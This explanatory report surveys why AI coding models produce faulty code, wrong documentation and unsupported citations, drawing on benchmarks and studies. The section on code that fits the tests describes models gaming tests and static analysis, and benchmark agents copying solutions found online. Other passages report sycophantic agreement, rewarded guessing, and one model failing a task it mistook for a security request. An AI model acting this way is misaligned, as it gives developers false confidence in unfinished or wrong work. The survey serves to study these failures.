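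The software equivalent is a placeholder that looks like a real value. Suppose the online shop's developer asks for a script that emails the day's sales to the manager, but does not give the mail server's address or the name of the database column that holds the amount. The model may fill in `smtp.example.com` and `orders.total`. The mail server does not exist, so the script fails on its first run and the developer corrects the address. If the database has a column called `total`, the query runs without an error. But if that column includes sales tax and the manager wants figures without it, every report will be too high. An agent with access to the database can look up the column names, but whether `total` includes tax may not be written down anywhere.

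### The same prompt, different programs

Language models pick among likely tokens with some randomness, so two developers who send the same prompt can receive different programs. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*. The program must fill the gaps in a text such as `a?a` so that the letters of a second text, such as `ab`, appear in it in order, as they do in `aba`. Only 7% of GPT-4o's programs for this problem were correct. Another 23% made the same mistake of not moving to the next letter of the second text after matching one. Given `ab??e` and `abcde`, these programs reported that no solution exists, although filling the gaps with `c` and `d` solves it.

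Asking several times and taking the most common answer would therefore have selected the wrong program. Turning off the randomness would make the answer repeatable, but the model might then repeat the most common mistake. Tests written by the same model can contain the mistake too. The example was not unusual. In a set of programming contest problems, GPT-4o succeeded in fewer than half of 100 attempts on a large fraction of the problems it could solve at all.

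GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models solve far more of these problems, but evaluators still don't trust a single run. The company Cognition runs each model five times on its coding benchmark, and the Ruby on Rails project runs each task three times. A developer who gets one good answer has only weak evidence that the next will be good, and a model that fails once may still be able to do the task.

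### Rewards for guessing

After pretraining, companies train a model further to make it helpful and accurate. The model could learn to admit ignorance at this stage, but it often doesn't. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes this partly to the people who rate answers during training. They tend to prefer confident, fluent answers, so a plausible invention can be rated higher than an honest "I don't know". The same kind of training makes models inclined to agree with the user. If a developer asks "this handles empty lists, right?", the model is more likely to say yes, even if the code doesn't handle them.

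Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that companies use to compare their models. SWE-bench, for example, is a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, and the model must write a patch that passes the project's tests. If a model has a 30% chance of fixing a bug, an attempt earns 0.3 points on average, while "I could not find the cause" earns zero, so a model scores higher if it always submits a patch. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for admitting ignorance.

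On a quiz of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini declined many questions and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. Kalai and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each question twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts disagreed. All four models then gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so a company that ranks its models by accuracy has a reason not to use this method.

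Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, a model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering and zero from declining. Answering has a positive expected score only if the model is more than 75% sure. A model maker has an interest in blaming leaderboards, but that doesn't change the arithmetic.

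Not everyone agrees that better incentives can solve the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) sets this account beside a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. The two positions are compatible because Xu and colleagues require the model to match the truth on every input, which a model that abstains doesn't try to do. A system that never hallucinates could still be no use to a programmer, such as the one Kalai and colleagues describe, which answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

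Researchers also dispute how much of the problem comes from incentives and how much from inability. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them experimentally. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that incentives matter. It examined the internals of ten fairly small open models and compared how strongly each leaned towards answering or abstaining before it produced its first word. The models leaned less towards answering when a question had no answer, so they carried some information about whether it could be answered. They still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, with a range of 11% to 41% across models. The parts of the model that favour answering act early in the calculation, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often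 too weak to reverse the lean towards answering.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers with a modest loss of accuracy, particularly for larger models. Training therefore explains at least part of why models give wrong answers when they lack the knowledge to answer correctly. Both studies used models much less capable than those behind current coding agents, and neither tested whether an agent would hand back an unfinished programming task.

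### Code that fits the tests

Companies also train coding models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program runs tests on the result, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Tests are only a partial specification, and the training rewards anything that gets past them. If the shop's only test called the averaging function on 4, 5 and 3 and expected 4.0, this code would earn the full reward:

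```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    return 4.0
```

Real cases are seldom this crude, but the tendency is well documented. Kadam's review found that training models or repairing code against any single automated measure invites gaming. Some fixes satisfied a static analysis tool but not the human reviewers. In some studies, models trained with reinforcement learning produced trivial code, which contains little for a tool to flag. Benchmark makers also have to guard against shortcuts. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a Cognition benchmark that gives a score of zero to runs in which the agent found a source containing the solution online.

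### What current models can do

Even so, the strongest models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, calls Claude Fable 5 the first model he would trust to run overnight. Anthropic makes that model and Cognition sells a coding agent built on such models, so neither is neutral, but both also rely on it for their own work. Models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

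Independent users see high scores too. In September, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used web framework, published results for 17 models. Scores ranged from 65% to 92%, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 tied for the highest. Failures are not always a matter of chance. Claude Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task phrased like a report from a security test, apparently because it mistook the request for a security problem. Claude Fable 5.1, given the same report, fixed every fault it listed.

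### Passing the tests and deserving a merge

Scores like these usually count patches that pass tests. Kadam reports that by September 2026 the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tasks people have checked. The benchmark has 500 bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, judges that it mostly measures the ability to fix simple bugs in well-known code. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 because it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have been trained on the tasks or their solutions.

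OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests checked so little that incomplete fixes passed, which can make a score too high. Others required details that the task description never mentioned, so correct solutions failed, which can make a score too low.

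METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested whether maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, would accept patches that pass the benchmark. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without being told which patches were machine-written. To see how strict the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches.

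Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, and some did not solve the reported problem. One disadvantage for the agents was that they had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after the first review. METR says it has not found a limit to what the models can do. The newest model it tested dates from 2025, so the share of rejected patches may well have fallen since.

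The study by Chong and colleagues tested even older models. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the other two, Ministral3 and Qwen3-Coder, were small enough to run on a laptop. Each model had one attempt per task and saw one file of the project. Tests could run on 143 of GPT-4o's patches, and 124 passed. Two researchers who read its patches closely judged 69 of 212 correct, and only 60 of those belonged to the seven projects that had tests. By their judgment, at least 64 of the 124 passing patches were therefore wrong. On FFmpeg, all 56 patches that reached the tests passed, but the researchers found only 10 correct among the 75 they read.

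Programmers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so the existing tests pass whether or not the bug is still there. GPT-4o returned the code unchanged in 15 cases, and unchanged code still passes any test it passed before. The 33% success rate is weak evidence of how models perform in late 2026, but the gap between the two measures comes from the tests and would affect any model.

Newer benchmarks try to grade code by the standards a maintainer would use. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes Cognition's benchmark, for which more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks and the conditions for merging each one. A patch that fails any essential condition scores zero. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which exposes tests that would pass with or without the fix. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150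 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Stronger models have appeared since, and Cognition has replaced the benchmark with a new version.

One of the tasks asked for a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that would print all of a program's warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line through the function and printed the others directly. The output is identical today, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, only the first line of each of these warnings will go to the new place. No test of the present behaviour could find this. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (Szych and Schwerk, 2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4, which each built a complete program through 14 prompts. Developers who reviewed the programs found problems, especially with readiness for real use, that the correctness tests could not reveal.

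### Ten steps at 95%

Long tasks, such as a change that takes a person a day, are harder to get right because they consist of many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. The chance that ten steps all succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For fifty steps it is under 8%. To have a 60% chance of completing fifty steps, the model would have to get each step right 99% of the time.

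Current agents do better than this because they run their code and repair the failures they see. Suppose that running the code reveals 80% of the failures and that a second attempt succeeds 95% of the time. Of every 100 steps, 95 succeed at once and 4 fail visibly, of which nearly all succeed on the second try. The success rate per step rises to 98.8%, and ten steps now succeed together 89% of the time. (All of these rates are invented for illustration, and real errors are not independent. A model that has misread the task will get several steps wrong together.)

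In the same calculation, the agent could not detect one in five of its initial failures. After it checked its work and repaired most of the others, it could not detect five in six of the remaining failures. A better agent therefore hands over fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them produce no error message.

An agent cannot find an error by running the code if the run looks the same with or without the error. This can happen when the agent calls a real but wrong function whose types happen to fit, when the code fails only on an input that nobody tried, or when only an attacker's file would trigger a security flaw, as in Kimi K3's archive importer. It can also happen when the agent makes a wrong assumption about the world outside the code. If an agent decides early on that a missing rating counts as zero, it may use the resulting averages to build a list of a shop's best products, a page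 for each brand and a weekly email to suppliers. It will write its own tests on the same assumption, so they will pass at every step.

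## What goes wrong in documentation and in answers without sources?

Developers also ask language models for code comments, user guides and answers to technical questions. An agent that has counted missing ratings as zero throughout a project will often write the project's documentation too. The computer ignores comments and documentation, so a wrong sentence in them cannot crash anything, but it does harm later when somebody believes it. Only about 4% of the errors that Tufano and colleagues collected concerned documentation, but a wrong sentence is much easier to overlook than a failed build.

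### One plausible docstring

In Python, the documentation of a function usually goes into a docstring, a piece of text directly below the function's first line. Many editors display it when someone types the function's name, so a developer can use a function without ever opening its code. Suppose the shop's developer asks a model to document the repaired averaging function:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
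    """Return the average rating, ignoring missing ratings.

    Raises ValueError if there are no ratings.
    """
    if not ratings:
        return 0
    return sum(r or 0 for r in ratings) / len(ratings)
```

Both statements are wrong but plausible. Most people would want an average to ignore missing ratings, and Python's standard function for averages raises this kind of error when a list is empty.

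Months later, a colleague builds a page of new products. The colleague reads the docstring and writes code that catches the `ValueError` and displays "no ratings yet". But the function returns 0 instead of raising the error, so every new product appears in the shop with zero stars. The colleague's tests may not reveal this either, because developers often replace a function with a stand-in when testing the code around it. A stand-in written from the docstring would raise the `ValueError`, and the tests would pass.

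Coding agents read docstrings as well, so the same sentence can mislead the next agent that works on the project.

### Kinds of error in generated documentation

Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, sorted the mistakes in comments that GPT-3.5 had written for Java functions. The two most common kinds concerned behaviour. In one case, the model wrote that the code raised an exception when a parameter was zero or negative. The code actually returned "not a number", and the model had been given that code. In another case, the model wrote that a returned object contained its start and end position in the source code. The object had no such fields, but the model had not seen the file that defined the object.

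Two rarer kinds of error are harder to detect automatically. One comment referred readers to the function `addOption`, which did not exist in the relevant classes. Another, for a library that writes compressed archives, claimed that any compression method on a certain list would work. The library supported only four methods, which the human comment named, but nothing in the code showed this limit.

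Documentation can also be wrong because developers change the code and forget to update the text beside it. *CASCADE* (2026), a study of such mismatches, gives the example of a docstring that described a function's matching as case-insensitive when it was case-sensitive. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports that most errors in generated comments are errors of meaning, often hallucinations, and that these account for the largest increase in errors when models write in languages other than English.

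Some useful information in code comments cannot be derived from the code. *Issue Retrieval and Verification Enhanced Supplementary Code Comment Generation* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) discusses a function named `pauseConsumers`. A model given only the code will write that the function pauses the consumer. The human comment adds that a paused consumer requests no more messages from the server, which a caller needs to know. That fact appeared in an issue report, the project's record of a problem and its discussion. When GPT-4o received selected sentences from such reports, its comments covered 88.4% of the additional information in human comments, up from 35.8%. The test favoured the method because it included only human comments that shared most of their words with a sentence in the report, and few projects record their reasons in such a usable form.

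### Measuring whether documentation is true

For years, researchers graded generated comments by how closely they resembled a human comment for the same code. BLEU, a common measure, counts shared words and phrases, so it is a poor measure of accuracy. For example, changing "ignoring missing ratings" to "including missing ratings" replaces only one word but reverses the meaning.

Kang and colleagues checked comments by hand. Three models each wrote one comment for each of 180 Java functions, and a researcher compared all 540 comments with the code and the original documentation. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments contained a wrong statement, as did a third of GPT-3.5's and at least half of those by StarCoder, an open model. Current models are much stronger, so these rates are out of date. The researchers also tried nine automatic measures on GPT-3.5's comments, including BLEU and asking a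 model whether the comment and code agreed. None distinguished accurate comments from inaccurate ones to a statistically significant degree, and this result may be less dated than the error rates.

Two studies from 2026 use newer models but do not count wrong statements. Petrachini, de França and Araújo (2026), in *Context Matters*, removed the docstrings of 6,932 functions in 12 established Python projects and had three low-cost models write new ones. The models saw the function alone, the class around it (a group of related functions and data), or the whole file. The new docstrings were closest to the human ones when the model saw the class and its existing documentation. They were also longer, with a median of 586 characters when the model saw only the function, compared with 94 for the human docstrings.

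Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the human docstring against two generated ones for about 1,000 functions. It put the human version first in 42% to 53% of comparisons when DeepSeek V3.2 or GPT-4o-mini wrote the generated docstrings, but in fewer than 10% when Gemini 3 Flash did, and Gemini's docstrings were the shortest. It marked a docstring down for wordiness in 54% of its explanations.

Extra length can come from invented detail, as in DeepSeek's descriptions of a function that guesses the character encoding of a web page. When DeepSeek saw the file's documentation, it correctly added that the program uses this guess only as a fallback. Without it, DeepSeek added remarks about server headers and memory use that the code did not support.

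The ranking may not be reliable, however. Two of the researchers ranked 20 sets of docstrings and agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance. The model agreed with each of them somewhat more than they agreed with each other, which Petrachini and colleagues take as support for using it. These results could equally mean that people have no settled idea of which docstring is best.

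Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues (2026) used only language models as judges in *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation*. Eight models wrote tutorials for PyMedPhys, an open-source library for medical physics, and four models from the same families graded them on nine criteria. The final scores ranged from 2.70 to 4.68 out of 5, and two Gemini models scored highest.

These scores are a weak guide to which documentation is true. The formula multiplies each result by a length factor, which is 1.2 for sections of 100 to 200 words and 1.0 for sections of 200 to 300. The hallucination grade contributes at most about a tenth of the total, so a text can gain more from shorter sections than from avoiding invented content, though accuracy and faithfulness are also graded separately. The meaning of the hallucination grade is also unclear, because a high value lowers a model's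 score, yet the Gemini models have the highest values and the paper reports low hallucination rates for them.

### Turning a comment into tests

A statement about behaviour can be run after all, if someone translates it into a test. Kang and colleagues automated this:

1. A model receives the comment and the function's name and parameters, but not the code inside the function. It lists the claims in the comment in the form "when this happens, the function does that".
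2. For each claim, the model writes three tests, using existing tests from the project as examples.
3. The program runs the tests and discards any that do not compile.
4. The more tests fail, the likelier it is that the comment is wrong.

The model must not see the function's code in the first step, or the tests it writes might match the code instead of the comment. For the shop's docstring, one claim would be that an empty list raises a `ValueError`. The test calls the function with an empty list, the function returns 0, and the developer learns which sentence is wrong. In a very similar real case from the study, an unknown column name should have given an empty result according to the comment, but the function raised an error.

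Using tests written by GPT-3.5, Kang and colleagues could remove 46% of the inaccurate comments while keeping 72% of the accurate ones. These figures don't cover mistakes about intent or references to things that don't exist, which tests seldom reveal.

Some good comments failed for reasons unrelated to their quality. One test needed a missing data file. Another comment stated only that a function was no longer supported. The model inferred that calling it would have no effect, and wrote a test that failed because the function still worked.

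*CASCADE* also uses tests generated from documentation. It argues for running them because a model asked directly whether code and documentation agree can change its answer when the question is reworded.

A failed test shows that the text and the code disagree, but not which of them is wrong. The docstring above is closer than the code to what the shop wants. If the developer edits the docstring to match the code, which counts missing ratings as zero, all the tests will pass but customers will still see the wrong average.

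### Rebuilding the code from its documentation

Tests can expose a false claim, but a docstring can also be useless because it leaves things out. The round-trip check covers both. Its idea is that good documentation should contain enough information for someone to write the function again. Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026), in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, built a tool called Documentary that works as follows:

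1. A model receives the file without the function's code, but with its name, parameters and current docstring, and writes the code.
2. The same model compares the new code with the original, lists the differences and decides whether the two are equivalent.
3. If they are not, the model revises the docstring so that it accounts for the differences. The docstring may have no more lines than the function.
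4. The tool repeats the process, up to five times by default. If that fails, the model deletes any statements that match nothing in the original code, and the tool tries once more.

One example comes from a program that converts web pages to plain text. The function `soft_br` had the docstring "Soft breaks", from which the model wrote code that printed a new line. The original code instead marked the start of a paragraph and stored two spaces for later use. After the docstring was revised to explain both steps, the model's code matched the original.

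Eghbali and colleagues tried the tool on 238 Python functions with GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, and ran the projects' own tests on the rebuilt code. It behaved like the original for 53.4% of the functions, compared with 34.0% when the model wrote the docstring in a single attempt. Each function took about 34 seconds and cost less than one cent on average. Eleven people who edited unfamiliar code with these docstrings rated them more helpful than the originals for understanding the code, at 3.76 against 2.58 out of 5. They took 6.48 minutes on average to finish with either set of docstrings.

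When the tool declared a docstring equivalent to the code, the tests confirmed this in only 66.4% of cases. A later passage of the paper gives 88.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. The model that writes the code also judges it, so the same misunderstanding can affect both steps. When judging, the model is instructed to ignore errors that the code does not raise explicitly. The shop's first averaging function, which crashed on an empty list, could therefore pass with a docstring that never mentions empty lists.

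A false sentence in a docstring can survive if it does not change the code that the model rebuilds from it. One accepted docstring describes a setting that lists which other websites may send requests to a server. It says that if nobody has configured the list, it "defaults to an empty tuple, allowing all origins". An empty tuple is an empty list of permitted sites, which normally permits none, so "allowing all origins" appears to be wrong. The model still rebuilds the code correctly because it needs only the words "empty tuple". An administrator who relies on the false claim could misjudge who has access.

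The procedure can also accept missing documentation. If a function has no docstring, the tool starts with an empty one and accepts it if the model guesses the code from the function's name and the rest of the file. The tool always treats the existing code as correct, so it would rewrite the shop's docstring to describe the faulty average exactly.

### Answers to technical questions

For a general question, such as how to centre an image on a web page, there may be no code to compare the answer with. An accepted answer on Stack Overflow, chosen by the person who asked the question, can be used instead. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, put 517 of the site's questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. They compared its answers sentence by sentence with the accepted ones and with other sources such as official documentation. They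 found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information and 77% were wordy.

Misunderstood questions were the most frequent problem. One developer's file-upload control did not appear on the page because the field lacked a suitable identifier, but ChatGPT gave advice on file paths and network permissions. Other answers contained invented functions or links to nonexistent pages. ChatGPT answered 58% of questions from after its release incorrectly, compared with 47% of older ones, as one would expect because its training data ended before then.

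Kabir and colleagues also asked 12 programmers, nearly all students, to judge answers to some of these questions. Although they had 20 minutes and could search the web, read documentation and run code, they failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven blamed the thorough, logical-sounding explanations. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of those ChatGPT answers were incorrect, though ChatGPT had been wrong on five of the eight questions. In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), developers preferred ChatGPT in 203 of 300 ratings, but their preference was only weakly related to whether they thought the answer was correct.

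These findings all concern a model from 2022 and 2023. On the short factual questions about programming in *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), GPT-5 scored 62.9 on average and GPT-4o 46.7, so newer models answer such questions better. Stronger models than GPT-5 have appeared since. The *CodeSimpleQA* scores can't be compared with the 52% from Kabir and colleagues, who counted any error in a long answer. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) also points out that Stack Overflow questions are mostly general questions about a language, while developers who use a chat window in their editor ask about their own project's code.

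### What a source saves

Suppose a chatbot answers, without citing a source, that a payment service accepts at most 100 requests per minute. The developer cannot easily test this limit, so they have to find the service's documentation, make sure it describes the right version, and locate the passage. The search ends there if the claim is true, but if the model made it up, the developer has no clear point at which to stop looking, because there is probably no page that denies it. False claims can therefore take the longest to check.

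Source attribution, a pointer from an answer to the document or code that supports it, lets a developer check the answer by opening one page and reading a paragraph. Participants in Kabir and colleagues' study asked for links to official documentation, and 93% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey consider source attribution at least somewhat important.

A model that answers only from its training data has no list of the documents behind a given sentence. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to the question, for instance in a library's documentation, and the software adds them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer and cites the passages it relies on. It can therefore use the current documentation even if its training ended before the library's latest version.

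*Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge* (Kou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote guides to 48 APIs, each a single function or type that a library offers to other programs, such as Android's media player. The system searched for relevant Stack Overflow posts, then had GPT-4o extract facts from them and check whether each fact followed from its post. Of the resulting statements, 96.2% were correct. Without the posts, GPT-4o reached 90.4% with a plain prompt and 93.2% with the best of three prompts.

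The remaining 38 errors come to a little under one per guide. Half of them (19) had no basis in any post, such as a `delete()` function for Java's linked lists, which have no such function. In 14 cases, the model misread a correct post. For example, one post explained that the media player could play an MP3 file without a file extension, but the guide claimed that the player accepted any audio file. The other 5 errors repeated a mistake in the post.

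Accuracy was 99.1% for popular APIs and 91.1% for the least popular ones. When the search found few posts, the model filled the empty sections from its training data. Retrieval therefore helped least with little-known APIs, which the training data also covered least.

### A citation that does not support the claim

According to *VeriCite* (2025), many systems treat citations as ordinary tokens. The model predicts a likely reference number as it predicts the next word, and nothing in this step compares the sentence with the cited passage.

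*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the model also used that source to produce the claim. For example, a model might give a developer advice about the old pandas `append` method that it recalled from training, and cite the current pandas documentation that its search returned. The link works and the page is about the right library, but the advice did not come from it.

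Unsupported citations take several forms. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), which deals with scientific papers, lists changed numbers, reversed meanings, claims broader than the source, and sources that support only part of the claim or none of it. The guide's claim about audio files is broader than its source. An unsupported citation is particularly misleading when the source is on the right topic. In an example from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum cites a calculus textbook that defines Taylor series as infinite sums.

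Measurements of how often this happens come mostly from outside software. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study of seven models by Wu et al. (not the secure-coding benchmark). Between 50% and 90% of the models' responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements were unsupported.

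A newer audit, *OpenBioRQ* (2026), examined citations in models' answers to biomedical research questions. Almost all the cited papers existed, but many did not fully support the claims they were cited for. Of 3,342 real papers that DeepSeek-V4 cited, 41.2% supported the claim, 45.8% supported it partly, and 13.1% did not support it. For Qwen3.6, the share with full support was 29.8%. Two models judged support from titles and abstracts and may have missed evidence deeper in the papers, so the shares with full support are probably somewhat too low.

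*Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 90 Stack Overflow questions and measured how much of each explanation could be traced to three programming textbooks. The median was 0% without retrieval and 22% to 40% with a basic retrieval system, depending on the model. An explanation that is not in the textbooks can still be correct, but a reader cannot use those textbooks to check it.

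Models are unreliable at checking references. *GhostCite* (2026) had 13 models with online search judge 100 academic references, half of them real. On average the models were right 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The only model above 50% scored that high by rejecting nearly everything, including 88% of the real references. An ordinary program can check that a link leads to an existing page, but somebody still has to read the page to see whether it supports the claim.

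## Why do prompts need repeated refinement?

Prompt refinement means rewording or adding to a request after an unsatisfactory answer. Developers often have to do this even when the model has followed the first request. A short request leaves most decisions about the program open, and the model makes them by choosing something plausible. The developer discovers a missing requirement only after seeing the result.

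### One request, three programs

Suppose the online shop has collected duplicate customer records, and the developer asks for "a function that removes duplicate customers". Each of these functions is a reasonable answer:

```python
def remove_duplicates_a(customers):
    unique = []
    for c in customers:
        if c not in unique:
            unique.append(c)
    return unique

def remove_duplicates_b(customers):
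    first = {}
    for c in customers:
        first.setdefault(c["email"], c)
    return list(first.values())

def remove_duplicates_c(customers):
    last = {}
    for c in customers:
        last[c["email"].lower()] = c
    return list(last.values())
```

Function A removes a record only if it matches an earlier one in every field. Function B treats records with the same email address as one customer and keeps the oldest. Function C also matches records by email address, but it ignores capitalization and keeps the newest.

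Ana has registered three times, first from Lisbon, then after moving to Porto, and finally from a phone that capitalised the first letter of her address.

| Record | Email | City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ana@mail.com | Lisbon |
| 2 | ana@mail.com | Porto |
| 3 | Ana@mail.com | Porto |

Function A returns all three records, B returns records 1 and 3, and C returns only record 3. C looks best here, but if two people in a household share an email address, B and C both delete one person's record.

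A developer who received function B might notice the Lisbon address and ask for the newest record instead. The next version keeps record 2 but still lists Ana twice, so the developer asks the model to ignore capitalization. After three messages, the developer still has not considered the household.

In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such gaps cause bugs. They gave 148 difficult Python tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and two experienced programmers examined the roughly 200 bugs each model produced. More than 80% of the bugs would have been visible to someone who read a plain-English description of what the code did. Gaps in the request caused the largest share of these visible bugs, 43.6% to 46.7% depending on the model. In some cases the model filtered out records the user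 expected to keep, or silently returned a substitute value where the user expected an error.

The tasks came from a benchmark, so "what the user expected" means what its hidden tests required. Some of these bugs may reflect tests stricter than the task description, a fault OpenAI also found in SWE-Bench Pro. But developers also have expectations they don't state in their prompts, and these work much like hidden tests.

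### How later messages can make things worse

A model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers, so a wrong answer influences the next one. Each new request may also require changes to code that already meets earlier requests.

In one of the ChatGPT conversations that Tufano and colleagues collected, a developer building an F# program asked for a `Yield` method that set all values to reasonable defaults. ChatGPT added it correctly, but when the developer asked it to extend the program to more types of data, the new version no longer contained any of the `Yield` methods. Tufano and colleagues found about 50 cases of incomplete or deleted features, mostly in conversations, and half of their interviewees had experienced the problem.

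In another conversation, ChatGPT called a method named `getElement` that did not exist for the type it was called on. When the developer reported the error, ChatGPT proposed several fixes, some of which used other invented names, and after a few exchanges it returned to a version with the original fault. An error message rules out one name but does not supply the right one, so the model had to keep guessing. The developer could probably have ended the loop by pasting in the type's documentation.

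A third developer wanted to extract information from photographed receipts. ChatGPT wrote a text pattern that matched the first examples, then patched it whenever a receipt had a different layout. The patches relied on assumptions about where each item appeared on the line and which items were always present. Later patches made some parts of the pattern optional without handling the cases where those parts were missing, so the program crashed. A sensible programmer would eventually have designed a proper parser, but the developer asked only for a repair each time.

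### The same task in one message or several

Such anecdotes don't show whether the conversation itself caused the failure, since the tasks might have been too hard for the model anyway. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models the same tasks in different ways. They took about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, covering Python functions, database queries, calls to other programs, school mathematics, table captions and summaries, and split each one into small pieces. For example, the first piece of one instruction asked only for a function that detects whether a bank account ever falls below zero. Later pieces added that the input was a list of transactions and that the balance started at zero.

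Fifteen models received each task in three forms:

1. The original instruction, in one message.
2. All the pieces as a bulleted list, in one message.
3. At most one piece per message, from a simulated user. A small language model played this user and chose the piece that best fitted the conversation.

Laban and colleagues ran every combination ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations. The bulleted list scored 95.1% as well as the original instruction on average, so little information was lost in the splitting. When the pieces arrived one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39%, and every model did worse on every task. These are the scores for some of the stronger models on the Python tasks:

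| Model | Original instruction | Bulleted list | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 70.9 |
| o3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

Most of the loss was in reliability. The models' best results on a task fell by 16%, but the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled, to about 50 points. A model could often still solve the task over several messages, but whether it succeeded in a given conversation depended much more on luck. Setting the randomness to the minimum didn't fix this, because a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

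Laban and colleagues traced the failures to four behaviors. The models proposed complete solutions too early and invented the missing details. They built on their own wrong attempts, which made the answers longer and longer. They gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and they wrote long replies whose assumptions got mixed up with the user's requirements. Two messages were enough to produce the effect. It did not appear when the models translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, presumably because each new message left the earlier translations valid.

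The simulated user is a simplification that could bias the result in either direction. It never changed its mind and eventually supplied every detail. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) add that a model got credit for its best attempt in the whole conversation but had only one attempt at the single message. For these reasons they think the real drop is larger. However, a developer would also report what was wrong with each attempt, whereas the simulated user only moved on to the next piece of the task.

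### Do newer models still have the problem?

Newer models still lose accuracy, though less so in programming. *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, an article on the news site The Decoder, reports that Laban's team repeated the test on these models. The average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python tasks.

The problem also seems to come more from habit than from a lack of ability. Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that the models remain capable but misjudge what the user means. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained five small open models to wait or ask when details were missing, and then to answer as they would have if everything had arrived at once. On mathematics problems, this closed 75% to 100% of the gap. Companies could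 presumably train larger models the same way.

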